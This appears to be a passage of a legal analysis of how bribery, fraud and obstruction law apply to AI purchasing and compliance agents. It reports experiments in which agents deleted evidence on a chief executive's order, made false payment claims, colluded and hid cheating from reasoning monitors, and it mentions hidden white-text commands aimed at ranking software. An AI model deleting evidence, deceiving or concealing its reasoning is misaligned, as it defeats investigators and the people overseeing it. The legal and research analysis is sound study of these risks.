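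The U.S. Supreme Court's *Perrin v. United States* (1979) confirmed that this includes bribes to private employees. An employee of a Louisiana company that sold geological data to oil companies was promised a share of the profits if he stole some of the data. Vincent Perrin, a geologist, joined the scheme to interpret it. The employee went to the FBI and let it record his conversations with the others. The interstate connection was slight, consisting of phone calls to a Texas firm and maps the firm sent to Louisiana by bus.

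Perrin argued that "bribery" had its common-law meaning, which covered only public officials. The Court replied that by 1961, 42 states had made it a crime to bribe at least some people in private jobs, such as bank employees and athletes. Fourteen of them, including New York, had general commercial bribery laws. The decision rejected the Second Circuit's approach in *U.S. v. Brecht*, where that court had thrown out a Travel Act charge based on New York's bribe-receiving offense.

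An email from the sales manager to a human at the importer could easily supply the interstate connection that the Travel Act requires. But the Act relies on the state's definition of bribery, so if giving something to software is not bribery in New York, sending the offer across a state line does not make it a federal crime.

### Improper performance in the United Kingdom

English law used to resemble New York's, with a 1906 statute that made it a crime to bribe agents and employees. The Bribery Act 2010 replaced that model with a test of improper performance, which depends on reasonable expectations of good faith, impartiality or trust. The principal's consent is not a separate element, though it will often change what a reasonable person expects.

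Section 1 requires the payer to intend that "a person" perform improperly, and the logistics agent is not a person. A prosecutor could argue that the relevant person is the importer, which buys through its software. A similar argument about the port authority in version C had some force because a port must apply its rules to everyone. It is weaker here because a private importer may choose a trucker for almost any reason and owes itself no duty of impartiality.

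The position changes if the company using the software buys for other people. A freight broker that uses an AI agent to choose trucking companies for its customers is a legal person, and those customers expect it to act in good faith. A trucking company that secretly pays the broker to make its software favor one bidder could be guilty of bribery, and might also face a charge under section 7 if its employee made the payment.

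The UK test could also cover the developer that built the importer's software. New York law depends on whether the developer is the importer's agent or fiduciary, while section 1 depends only on what a reasonable person would expect of somebody doing the developer's job. If the developer runs a ranking service and tells customers that the service is neutral, they can reasonably expect impartiality even if the developer has never agreed to act as their agent.

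### Honest-services fraud and the missing duty

Honest-services fraud is the closest federal equivalent of commercial bribery. The offense protects the right to another person's loyal service. It once covered many kinds of disloyalty, but the Supreme Court limited it to bribery and kickback schemes in 2010, according to SCOTUSblog's *Skilling v. United States*. Prosecutors had accused Jeffrey Skilling, a former chief executive of the energy company Enron, of misleading people about the company. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Narrows the Honest Services Fraud Statute* explains that his conduct fell outside the offense because prosecutors had not alleged that he took side payments from a third party.

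The offense still centers on paying a human buyer. The Congressional Research Service's *Bribery, Kickbacks, and Self-Dealing* describes the typical kickback as a share of profits for an employee who steers the employer's business to a supplier. The Federalist Society notes that courts have applied the theory to an employee who paid vendors reasonable prices but took kickbacks from them. Lower courts disagree about whether a private-sector case requires foreseeable economic harm. A person who offers a bribe can be guilty even if the recipient refuses it.

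All of these cases require someone who owes a fiduciary duty. The Supreme Court's examples were an employee's duty to an employer, a union official's to the members and a public official's to the public. Lower courts have suggested others, such as a stockbroker's duty to a customer. If the sales manager gets the software to abandon its policy of choosing the cheapest trucker, the importer loses a good decision but is not deprived of anyone's honest services, because only a person can owe a legal duty.

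A prosecutor might argue that the developer owes the duty, because its model decides where the importer's money goes. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Percoco v. United States* (2023) makes that argument harder. Joseph Percoco left his post as a senior aide to New York's governor for eight months to run the governor's reelection campaign. During that time he took $35,000 from a real-estate company that wanted to avoid having to sign an agreement with labor unions. Shortly before returning to his post, he called a state agency, which dropped the requirement the next day.

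The trial judge had told jurors that Percoco owed the public a duty if he "dominated and controlled" government business and officials relied on him because of a special relationship. The Supreme Court held that this test was too vague. A developer whose model makes every purchase could be said to dominate the importer's buying, and the importer relies on the developer. *Percoco* concerned duties to the public, but the same objection applies equally to a duty based on a software company's influence over its customers.

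Outsiders can still owe a duty after *Percoco*. A private person can become the government's actual agent by agreement, and a developer could likewise agree to buy on the importer's behalf. One appeals court has gone further and recognized a fiduciary duty in informal relationships where one party acts for another's benefit and leads it to relax its usual care. A developer that tells customers they no longer need to compare prices roughly fits that description. But other courts do not accept such a broad definition, and *Percoco* gives them another reason for caution.

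### Lying to the software

Ordinary wire fraud requires a material deception aimed at obtaining money or property, but it does not require disloyalty. Two Supreme Court decisions, from 2023 and 2025, distinguish a supplier that hides something from one that lies to get a contract.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023) concerned a $750 million construction project in Buffalo, New York. Louis Ciminelli's company paid a lobbyist $100,000 to $180,000 a year to help it win state-funded work. Ciminelli, the lobbyist and a board member of the nonprofit that ran the bidding then wrote the requirements to fit Ciminelli's company. Prosecutors argued that this was wire fraud because it deprived the nonprofit of information it needed to spend its money well, and so of its "right to control" its assets. The Court unanimously rejected this theory because such information is not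 a traditional form of property. An importer that doesn't know a trucker paid for a high ranking has also lost useful information, but that loss alone does not make the payment wire fraud.

In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a painting contractor won work on two Philadelphia landmarks by promising to buy about $6.4 million in supplies from a disadvantaged business. That business only passed invoices along for a fee. The state was satisfied with the painting, and the contractor argued that nobody had lost anything. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions because the contractor had used a lie to obtain the state's money. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) describes the injury in such cases as the victims' spending money in reliance on lies.

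If the sales manager falsely tells the logistics agent that all the drivers have passed security checks, and the agent awards the contract on that basis, the sales manager may be guilty of wire fraud even if every container arrives on time. The defense would argue that nobody was deceived, because no human at the importer read the statement. Deception normally means causing a false belief, and the law does not recognize beliefs in software.

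Wire fraud punishes the scheme whether or not it succeeds, so prosecutors need not prove that anyone believed the lie. According to the 2019 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Bribery, Kickbacks, and Self-Dealing*, the deception also need not be aimed at the person defrauded. The importer set up its software to act on what truckers tell it, and the sales manager lied to that software to get the importer's money. In England, the Fraud Act settles the point by covering false statements submitted to a machine. An American court would probably reach the same result, because otherwise suppliers could lie freely to any company that automates its purchasing.

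It is less clear which lies are serious enough to count as material. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Broadens Wire Fraud Liability to Include Fraudulent Inducement* (2025) quotes the Court's statement that materiality depends on a misrepresentation's effect on its "recipient". Suppose the model prefers family-owned companies, and the sales manager falsely claims that the trucking company is one. The lie decides the contract, though most human buyers would not care. It is material if the model is the recipient, but it may not be if courts ask what would influence a reasonable person.

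*Kousisis* left the standard for materiality open, and lower courts have disagreed about whether a scheme must be capable of deceiving a person of ordinary prudence. The Seventh Circuit declined to adopt a rule that would invite con men to prey on people with below-average judgment. The same reasoning could protect a company whose software is easy to fool.

A hidden command, such as white text on a white page with an instruction for the software to rank a company first, would be harder to charge as a lie because it contains no statement that could be false. But fraud also covers concealment of material facts, so a prosecutor could argue that hiding the command from human readers was the deception.

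### Practice Fusion and the paid alerts

A company has already been punished for selling influence over software that shapes other people's decisions. Practice Fusion made electronic health records software that showed doctors automated alerts while they treated patients. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion asked an opioid company for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion promoted the alert as a good return on investment, and the opioid company's marketing department paid for it and helped design it.

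The government alleged kickbacks in thirteen other arrangements. Drug companies allegedly helped choose the medical guidelines behind an alert and the criteria that triggered it, and sometimes drafted its wording. The alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards.

Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion with two felonies: violating the Anti-Kickback Statute, a federal health care law, and conspiring with the opioid company to violate it. In 2020 Practice Fusion admitted the opioid scheme and entered a deferred prosecution agreement. It agreed to pay a criminal fine of $25,398,300, forfeit nearly $1 million and pay about $118.6 million in civil settlements, of which up to $5.2 million was for states. The civil settlements resolved both kickback claims and claims that the company had misrepresented its software's capabilities to get it certified.

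The agreement required Practice Fusion to get an independent organization's approval before using any sponsored alert and to publish documents about its conduct on a website. The Justice Department called the case the first criminal action against a vendor of health records software. Purdue Pharma, the opioid company, pleaded guilty later that year to charges that included conspiring to pay these kickbacks.

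Nobody had to decide whether the alerts were disloyal or had a state of mind, because the money went to the company that controlled them. The Anti-Kickback Statute also made the case easier than a commercial bribery case would have been. It prohibits paying or taking money for recommending or arranging purchases that a federal health program may pay for. It doesn't require a fiduciary duty, which mattered because Practice Fusion was the doctors' software supplier, not their employee. No equally broad federal statute covers the importer's trucking contracts, so a prosecutor would have to rely on the bribery and fraud laws described above.

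### Three ways to win the trucking contract

The sales manager could offer the importer an open discount, pay the software's developer for a better ranking without the importer's knowledge, or give something to the software alone. The table shows the probable results and splits the second option by who takes the money and what the developer has promised.

| What the sales manager does | United States (New York and federal law) | United Kingdom |
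|---|---|---|
| Gives the importer a discount on the invoice | Lawful | Lawful |
| Pays an engineer at the developer behind the developer's back | Commercial bribery | Bribery |
| Pays a developer that has agreed to buy for the importer | Commercial bribery | Bribery |
| Pays a developer that only licenses the software but promises neutral rankings | Possibly wire fraud | Arguably bribery |
| Pays a developer that only licenses the software and promises nothing about rankings | Probably no bribery or fraud | Probably no bribery |
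| Gives computing credits to the software alone | Probably no bribery or fraud | Probably no bribery |

The discount is lawful because the benefit goes to the principal, even if the software responds to the word "sale" more strongly than a sensible buyer would. The sales manager would break the law only by lying about the discount, for example by inventing a higher regular price, or by sending it to an employee's private account.

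Paying the engineer is the clearest crime in the table, even though the engineer owes no duty to the importer. The engineer works for the developer and betrays that employer by changing the rankings for money. If the developer's management approves the deal and takes the money itself, the engineer is no longer betraying the developer, so a prosecutor must show that the developer owed a duty to the importer.

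Much therefore depends on the contract between the developer and the importer. If the developer discloses there that truckers can pay for placement, the importer will struggle to claim that the payment was secret. Courts may still have to decide whether a sentence deep in the terms of service amounts to consent, especially if the importer's own software accepted those terms. If the developer promises neutral rankings in the contract while selling placement, it is obtaining its subscription fee by lying, as in *Kousisis*. The sales manager would be party to that fraud only if the manager knew of the promise and intended to help the developer deceive its customers. A developer that says nothing about its rankings is better protected by *Ciminelli*, although rules on misleading advertising may still apply.

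Computing credits are the hardest case to fit into existing law. Suppose the sales manager adds $5,000 in credits to the software's account, and in response the software awards the whole contract at $1,050 per container. Judging by Baltaji and Varshney's games, some models might do this. The importer pays $50,000 a year more than the rival would have charged and receives $5,000 in credits it never asked for. If a human manager had taken the $5,000, the sales manager would have committed a felony in New York.

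This result is defensible. The credits belong to the importer, which could have set its software to ignore side benefits, and the criminal law does not usually protect a company from its own poor purchasing. But the sales manager has exploited a known weakness to overcharge a customer. A law against this would be hard to write, because computing credits are economically a small discount in an unusual form. They are harmful only because the software gives them more weight than its owner does.

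## Obstruction of justice involving AI agents

A bribery investigation gives people a reason to pay witnesses and destroy records, and AI agents can do both. Suppose a US grand jury is investigating the importer's port payments. The importer's software might offer money to a witness or delete its messages with the inspector, and an outsider might offer the software something to change a report. Some obstruction offenses apply only to people who influence another human being. Others cover interference with a record or a proceeding, and these fit AI agents better.

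### What each US offense protects

| Section of title 18 | What it protects | Does it need a person to influence? | Usual maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201(b)(3) and (4) | Sworn testimony | Yes, the witness | 15 years |
| 1510(a) | Information on its way to federal criminal investigators | Probably, because it requires bribery | 5 years |
| 1512(b) | Testimony, records and reports to law enforcement | Yes, "another person" | 20 years |
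| 1512(c) | Evidence for an official proceeding | No | 20 years |
| 1519 | Records that matter to a federal investigation | No | 20 years |
| 1503 | Jurors, court officers and the work of the courts | No, under its general clause | 10 years |
| 1505 | Proceedings before federal agencies and Congress | No | 5 years |

Section 201 makes it one offense to offer a witness money and another for the witness to take it. As with officials, it also has a lesser offense of paying someone because of their testimony or absence, which does not require the payer to act corruptly.

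Section 1510 once covered misrepresentation, threats and force as well as bribery. According to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Processes*, Congress narrowed it to bribery in 1982. The same law created section 1512.

Sections 1503 and 1505 have general clauses against corruptly obstructing the work of a court or an agency. FindLaw's *Definitions for certain provisions* defines "corruptly" in section 1505 as acting with an improper purpose, "personally or by influencing another". A person acting alone can therefore commit the offense by concealing or destroying a document.

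### Consciousness of wrongdoing

The Supreme Court's *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) shows what prosecutors must prove about a person's state of mind. Arthur Andersen audited Enron. In October 2001, when an SEC investigation looked likely, a partner and an in-house lawyer reminded staff to follow the firm's document retention policy. The partner told a training meeting that if staff destroyed a file under the normal policy the day before someone sued, "that's great". Employees destroyed large numbers of documents until the SEC served the firm with a subpoena in November.

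A jury convicted the firm under section 1512(b) of corruptly persuading its employees to withhold or alter documents. The Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the trial judge had let the jury convict even if the firm honestly believed its conduct was lawful. Only people conscious of wrongdoing can "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuade others. The Court added that many companies have retention policies, partly to keep information from the government, and that telling employees to follow a valid policy is not ordinarily wrongful.

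The judge had also failed to require a link to a particular proceeding. Under section 1512, the proceeding need not have started, but the Supreme Court held that the persuader must have a particular one in mind.

Prosecutors had charged Arthur Andersen with persuading others to destroy records because section 1512 did not then punish people who destroyed records themselves. Congress closed that gap in 2002 by adding sections 1512(c) and 1519. Congress had in mind people who shred documents by themselves, but the change also matters for AI agents, because a manager who uses software to delete files has not persuaded anybody and would have had a good defense under the old law.

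### The limits of section 1512(c)(2)

Section 1512(c) has two parts. The first covers altering, destroying or concealing a record to keep it out of an official proceeding or make it unreliable there. The second applies to anyone who corruptly "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes" such a proceeding. Prosecutors used the second part against Joseph Fischer, whom they accused of joining the breach of the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

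In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court voted six to three to limit 18 U.S.C. § 1512(c)(2) to conduct that impairs, or attempts to impair, the availability or integrity of things used in an official proceeding. These things include documents, witness testimony and intangible information, and the provision also covers creating false evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Fischer v. United States* (2024) explains that the majority did not want (c)(2) to make (c)(1) and several other obstruction statutes redundant.

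A person who has an AI agent create a false invoice for a grand jury would still fall within section 1512(c)(2). If someone instead gets a court's scheduling software to postpone a hearing, section 1512(c)(2) probably does not apply because the evidence is intact, and a prosecutor would have to rely on section 1503.

### A settlement agent pays for silence

A former logistics clerk has sued the importer over unpaid wages. The clerk also saw the port payments and has a subpoena from the grand jury. The importer's settlement agent offers $15,000 for the wage claim and another $20,000 if the clerk does not testify.

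The clerk is a human witness, so sections 201(b)(3) and 1512(b) prohibit this kind of offer. It is harder to find a guilty person on the importer's side. If an in-house lawyer told the agent to keep the clerk away from the grand jury, the lawyer is guilty under the innocent-instrument rule. An instruction to "settle and keep it confidential" is much weaker evidence because confidentiality clauses are common in settlements. After *Arthur Andersen*, a lawyer who expected an ordinary clause would have a strong defense.

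Prosecutors may have better evidence here than in the port example, because a settlement usually needs a signature. A lawyer who reads the $20,000 term, understands it and signs has adopted the offer. But if the clerk rejects the offer before any human at the importer sees it, prosecutors may have nobody to convict.

If the clerk accepts, the clerk can be guilty under section 201(b)(4) even if nobody at the importer knew of the offer, because the offense depends on what the witness agreed to do for the money and does not require that the payer be guilty.

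If the clerk had no testimony to give and was only thinking of calling the FBI, the relevant provisions, instead of section 201, would be section 1510 and the part of section 1512(b) on keeping information from law enforcement. Both would still require a human who intended to buy the clerk's silence.

### An outsider makes an offer to an AI compliance reviewer

The importer also uses an AI system to review its broker payments, and its lawyers plan to give the system's report to the grand jury. The broker from version A finds out and offers the system $2,000 in computing credits to remove the inspector's share from its findings.

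The broker's guilty intent is easy to show, because the broker is human and stated the offer's purpose. But section 1512(b) requires corrupt persuasion of "another person", and the reviewer is not a person. A prosecutor could argue that the broker was persuading the importer, since a company is a person in law. That reading is strained because no human at the importer changed their mind and the importer wanted an accurate report.

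Section 1512(b) also covers "misleading conduct toward another person", which gives the prosecutor a better argument. Although the reviewer is not a person, the importer's lawyers are, and the broker wanted them to rely on a false report and so withhold the truth from the grand jury.

Section 1510, set out alongside the U.S. Code's *Theft or alteration of record or process; false bail*, prohibits using "bribery" to stop any person from informing an investigator. The importer is a person with information to give, but it is doubtful whether the section applies because, as in commercial bribery cases, a court may decide that nobody can bribe software.

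The record-tampering offenses avoid the problem because they do not require the broker to influence anyone. If the reviewer deletes the finding, the broker has caused a record to be altered. Section 1519 also covers false entries, so it would apply if the reviewer left the inspector's share out of a new report to make the payment look innocent.

If the reviewer refuses the offer, section 1512(c) can still apply because it covers attempts. Section 1519 does not, and under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, the government must prove that the defendant actually altered, destroyed, concealed or falsified a record. But section 1519 covers any federal investigation, including one that the defendant only expects, while section 1512(c) requires an "official proceeding". The Congressional Research Service notes that several courts have required something more formal than a "mere investigation".

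| What the broker has in mind | Reviewer changes the report | Reviewer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A grand jury | Sections 1512(c) and 1519 | Attempt under section 1512(c) |
| Only an informal FBI inquiry | Section 1519 | Probably neither |

The bottom right cell shows a gap in the law. If the broker had made the same failed offer to a human reviewer, section 1512(b) would have covered it, because that section punishes attempts to keep information from law enforcement and does not require an official proceeding.

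### An agent deletes its own messages

A letter from prosecutors about the port payments arrives in the importer's logistics inbox. The logistics agent processes the letter and, without being told to by any human, deletes its exchange with the inspector.

The deleted messages are plainly records, but section 1519 requires someone to destroy them knowingly and with intent to obstruct. If no human knew about the deletion, the case has the same gap as version B. Prosecutors would look at what people did before and afterward:

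- **A manager who ordered the deletion** after seeing the letter is the easiest to convict, under the innocent-instrument rule.
- **An engineer who had told the agent to remove anything that might create liability** is a harder case. If the engineer wrote the instruction a year earlier, with no investigation in mind, it shows a bad attitude to records but probably not an intent to obstruct this investigation.
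- **A manager who discovers the deletion and hides it** can commit a new offense, for example by having the backup copy destroyed. Merely failing to report the deletion is much weaker evidence.

Automatic deletion raises the question from *Arthur Andersen* again. Suppose the importer's software deletes messages after 90 days, and a manager who has read the letter lets it continue. The manager may have forgotten the setting. But if the manager writes to the software team that day to make sure the 90-day rule is working, the manager looks much more like the Andersen partner, and a jury could infer that the manager wanted the messages gone. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the manager was conscious of wrongdoing.

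Whether the deletion worked also matters. In *United States v. Katakis* (2015), the defendant meant to delete emails, but the government failed to prove that he had succeeded. The Ninth Circuit held that moving emails to a "deleted items" folder did not count as concealment under section 1519. If the importer's agent only moved its messages to such a folder, a prosecutor would need to charge the manager who ordered it with an attempt under section 1512(c).

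An agent can also pay someone to destroy paper records. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a platform where AI agents hire people for physical tasks. A worker who collected and shredded a box of port documents without knowing about the investigation would be innocent. If nobody at the importer had wanted the documents destroyed, there would be no guilty mind, even though a human did the shredding.

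### An experiment on deleting evidence

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, April 2026) reports a test of whether AI agents would destroy evidence for a company. Each of the 16 models, all from 2024 and 2025, went through the same fictional scenario ten times, as an agent monitoring staff messages at a cryptocurrency firm. One employee wrote that he had found evidence of fraud and would confront the chief executive, then tell federal investigators. He later wrote that he was trapped and bleeding in the basement. The chief executive told the agent that he had dealt with the employee "permanently" and asked it to delete the employee's messages.

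The agents deleted incriminating messages in 105 of the 160 runs, or 66%. In 85 of those runs, they explicitly reasoned about the fraud or violence first. Seven models complied every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten of its runs.

The setting was highly artificial. The agents' instructions put profit first and told them to delete messages to protect the firm from criminal liability, so the test measured obedience more than initiative. Small changes in wording also affected whether models complied. GPT-4.1 complied in every run of the final version, but had refused in earlier trials when the chief executive mentioned murder outright. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had sometimes complied when the signs of harm were subtler. Some of the models that refused may have recognized that they were being tested. Rivasseau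 tried to check by asking them, but asking made them more likely to suspect a test.

The experiment is legally similar to the case of the manager who orders the deletion. The chief executive had the intent, and the employee's message made a federal investigation easy to foresee, so section 1519 would fit well. The results provide little evidence of how often an agent would delete records on its own, but they suggest that someone who wanted evidence destroyed could often have found software to do it. Using human helpers is riskier for that person. At Arthur Andersen, for example, a partner warned the head of the Enron team about the shredding, and the head of the team later pleaded guilty to witness tampering.

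### Perverting the course of justice

English law has a broader common-law offense, perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A person commits it by doing an act that tends to pervert the course of justice and intending that result. The act does not have to succeed or influence another person.

In the leading case, *R v Vreones* (1891), the defendant tampered with sealed samples from a cargo of wheat that arbitrators might later have examined. No arbitrator relied on the samples, but the court upheld his conviction because he had tried to create false evidence for a tribunal.

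If the broker made the offer to the AI reviewer in an English case, this offense would probably apply even if the reviewer refused, because the offer tended to corrupt the evidence and the broker intended it to. If the inquiry could lead to court proceedings, the offense could therefore cover the failed offer that neither section 1512(c) nor section 1519 covers.

The offense also covers offering a witness money, but a prosecutor must still find a human who intended to interfere with the evidence. A witness who takes money to hide information about a serious crime may be guilty of a lesser offense under the Criminal Law Act 1967. The Act allows reasonable compensation for the harm the crime caused, so an honest settlement with a victim is lawful.

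The deletion is harder to prosecute because the offense requires a positive act. A manager who merely left automatic deletion running would have a good defense, but one who answered "good idea" when the agent proposed deleting the messages would not. Krook notes that a few words of encouragement can make someone an accessory in English law. An accessory needs a principal offender, and software cannot be one. But if the agent was waiting for approval, the manager's answer caused the deletion and could make the manager the principal.

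### AI arbitrators

Arbitrators are private judges whom the parties to a dispute agree to use instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The software analyzes the claims and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs.

A party that wants to buy the result can therefore still try to bribe a person. In England, that would be an ordinary case under section 1 of the Bribery Act, because people expect arbitrators to be impartial. A party might also address an offer to the software in the party's own documents, hoping the human would approve a biased draft. There appears to be no reported case of this.

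The US offenses that require an official proceeding would not normally cover such an offer. Justia's *Definitions for certain provisions; general provision* (2020) lists proceedings before federal courts, grand juries, Congress and federal agencies, but not private arbitration. *Vreones* suggests that English law could apply. In the United States, the losing party could ask a court to cancel the decision under the Federal Arbitration Act, which covers awards obtained by "corruption, fraud, or undue means". The arbitrator need not be corrupt, but the losing party would have to show that the offer was connected to the result.

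## Reasoning traces and action logs as evidence of intent

An investigator who examined the port payment could find two kinds of record. The action log lists the messages the logistics agent exchanged, the tools it used, the $4,800 it sent and any approval a human gave. The reasoning trace is the text the agent's model produced while working out what to do. In version A, the trace might include a line such as "part of the fee goes to the inspector, but paying is cheaper than waiting", and human defendants rarely write down anything so explicit.

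To prove that a human intended a bribe, a prosecutor would still have to connect that line to a person who saw it before the payment, gave the instruction behind it, or deliberately avoided seeing it. The action log may provide that connection if it shows who opened the exchange and when. In the port example, nobody opened the exchange until the next quarter, so for this payment the trace is evidence only about the software.

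A trace can also point to a human instruction. If the agent wrote that the logistics manager wanted inspectors "looked after", investigators should search for the manager's message. Without it, the agent's statement is weak evidence, because agents sometimes make up instructions, as they did in Gervais and Nay's simulated negotiations.

### Whether a trace gives the real reason

A model's stated reasoning is not always what produced its answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%, so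 someone who relied on the traces would usually have missed the reason for the switch.

Reasoning traces can still reveal cheating that actions alone do not. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to look for cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the instances of two common cheats when it could read the reasoning, but only 60% when it saw just the actions. When the researchers then penalized the programming model in training for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

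Those models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages may not hold for current agents. But the experiments suggest that a trace that contains no improper purpose is poor evidence of an innocent one. An explicit plan to pay an inspector, followed by the payment, is much stronger evidence of what caused the agent's behavior, though it is still not evidence of a human's intent.

### Classifying intent from the reasoning alone

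In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) tried to identify intent on a larger scale by studying 2,583 emails that AI agents sent each other in 20 simulated years of Andon Labs' competitive vending business. An AI judge looked for false statements, manipulation, collusion and threats, and ordinary software then checked factual claims against the simulation's records. Together, they flagged 12.6% of the emails.

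A separate AI judge read only the reasoning the agent produced just before sending each email. For flagged emails, the judge decided whether the agent had explicitly formed the improper plan. For the others, the judge looked for a knowing misrepresentation that the email itself did not reveal.

Reasoning was available for 218 flagged emails. The judge found explicit intent in 33 of them (15%), most of which involved collusion. The judge found no explicit intent in the 131 emails flagged for false factual claims, but identified 69 unflagged emails whose reasoning showed hidden deception.

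The researchers repeated the process with judges from two other model families. The new judges agreed with the original about 93% and 94% of the time on the broad classification of emails, but they disagreed much more about hidden deception, finding 91 and 131 cases where the original found 69. A human check of 50 emails matched the first judge's classifications 92% of the time, but the person who labeled them had also written the rules, and the check did not cover the judge's reading of intent. The judges also saw only summaries of the agents' reasoning, so they could have missed plans that the summaries left out.

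The 137 false claims about payments show why intent is hard to infer even from good records. The agents could have checked every claim in their bank ledgers, and in 73% of cases the agent had read its ledger within the previous simulated day. A jury might well conclude that a human bookkeeper who did the same was lying. Li and colleagues conclude that their evidence neither establishes intent nor rules it out, since the agents may have failed to use what they had read.

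A classifier like this could help the importer decide which payments to review, but its flags would be weak proof in court. Suppose it caught all 20 improper payments in a year and wrongly flagged only 1% of the other 19,980. It would produce about 200 false alarms, so only one flag in eleven would be correct. A prosecutor would do better to show the jury the exchange itself.

### Getting the records into a US court

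A prosecutor must first authenticate the records by offering enough evidence for a jury to find that they are what the prosecutor claims. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) allows this with evidence that a process or system produces an accurate result. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person's written certificate can replace live testimony. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes an official memo that considered abolishing Rule 901(b)(9) but warned of unintended consequences for simple machine-generated evidence, which includes ordinary payment logs.

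The payment is fairly easy to authenticate because the bank and the broker have their own records to compare with the importer's. A certificate can show that the model generated the reasoning trace at a particular time, but not that the trace explains the payment correctly.

The next obstacle is hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. The federal rules define a statement as something a *person* asserts, so the agent's own words probably fall outside the hearsay rule. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence, gives another reason in its *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026): the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

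The broker's message is different because a human wrote it. A prosecutor could use it to show what information the AI agent had, which is not a hearsay use. Using it to prove that the inspector got a share would require a hearsay exemption or exception, such as the exemption for statements by a party's agent, if the broker legally was that party's agent.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would extend the hearsay rule to AI. According to *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum 2026), he is concerned that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Under his proposal, courts would use existing hearsay exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit. For a reasoning trace, an obvious candidate is the exception for a speaker's statement of their own intent or plan. But that exception assumes a speaker with a mind, so a court would still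 have to decide whether software can have one.

### Expert reliability and proposed Rule 707

If an expert testifies about why the agent paid, Rule 702 requires the testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. An expert who relied on an AI classifier would have to defend it, and the defense could use the disagreement among the judges in Li and colleagues' study to challenge it.

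Rule 702 does not clearly apply if a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standards to that evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that the original wording, "machine-generated evidence", would literally cover a computer printout. The advisory committee's revised draft refers to artificial intelligence instead. It would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would require notice to the other side.

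Either version would apply only to output that would count as expert testimony if a human witness gave it. An action log of payments would therefore normally fall outside the rule, while a classifier's finding that the agent "intended to bribe" would fall within it. Whether the rule covers a reasoning trace would probably depend on how the trace is used. A prosecutor who offers it to show what text preceded the payment is not offering an opinion. Using it as a reliable explanation of the agent's behavior is much closer to offering one, and the prosecutor would then have to address experiments like the one by Chen and colleagues.

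Rule 707 is not in force. The public comment period ended in February 2026, and the advisory committee decided in May not to advance the rule. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the judiciary's Standing Committee, which oversees the process, sent the rule back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The advisory committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needed the rule, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

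### Direct evidence of purpose, or a mind read into text

The argument for showing jurors the trace is that it is unusually direct evidence. The agent produced it before the payment, with no trial in view, whereas prosecutors usually have to infer a person's purpose from conduct and later explanations. Soltes compared such logs to mens rea for this reason. A trace could also help investigators who use Mukherjee and Chang's method to look for the responsible humans. If the trace shows that the agent repeatedly weighed the cost of delay but never the legality of a payment, investigators could infer something about the goals the importer had set.

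The objection to using reasoning traces as evidence of intent is that they read like human thoughts, because models learn to write from human text. Jurors who see "I will pay the inspector so that he ignores the certificate" may treat it as a confession and attribute it to the importer, the only defendant. They could then overlook that prosecutors have no evidence of what any employee knew.

The objection justifies limiting how prosecutors use a trace, but not excluding it altogether. A trace can show what information reached the agent, which option the agent took and what a human would have learned by reading it. A judge can tell jurors that the trace is not a statement by the company or evidence of an employee's state of mind. Furman's committee suggests a similar warning in its draft note on Rule 707, that jurors should not assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.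 If the remaining risk of confusion substantially outweighs the trace's probative value, Rule 403 already lets the judge exclude it.

### Conversations with AI tools and legal privilege

The manager's conversations with a chatbot may be better evidence of human intent than anything the agent wrote. Suppose the manager reads the inspector's exchange and asks a chatbot how much trouble the company is in. That question shows knowledge, and the manager may want to keep it from prosecutors.

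Two protections could apply. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers material prepared for litigation. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan rejected both for about 31 documents, seized by FBI agents, that recorded Bradley Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defenses after receiving a grand jury subpoena.

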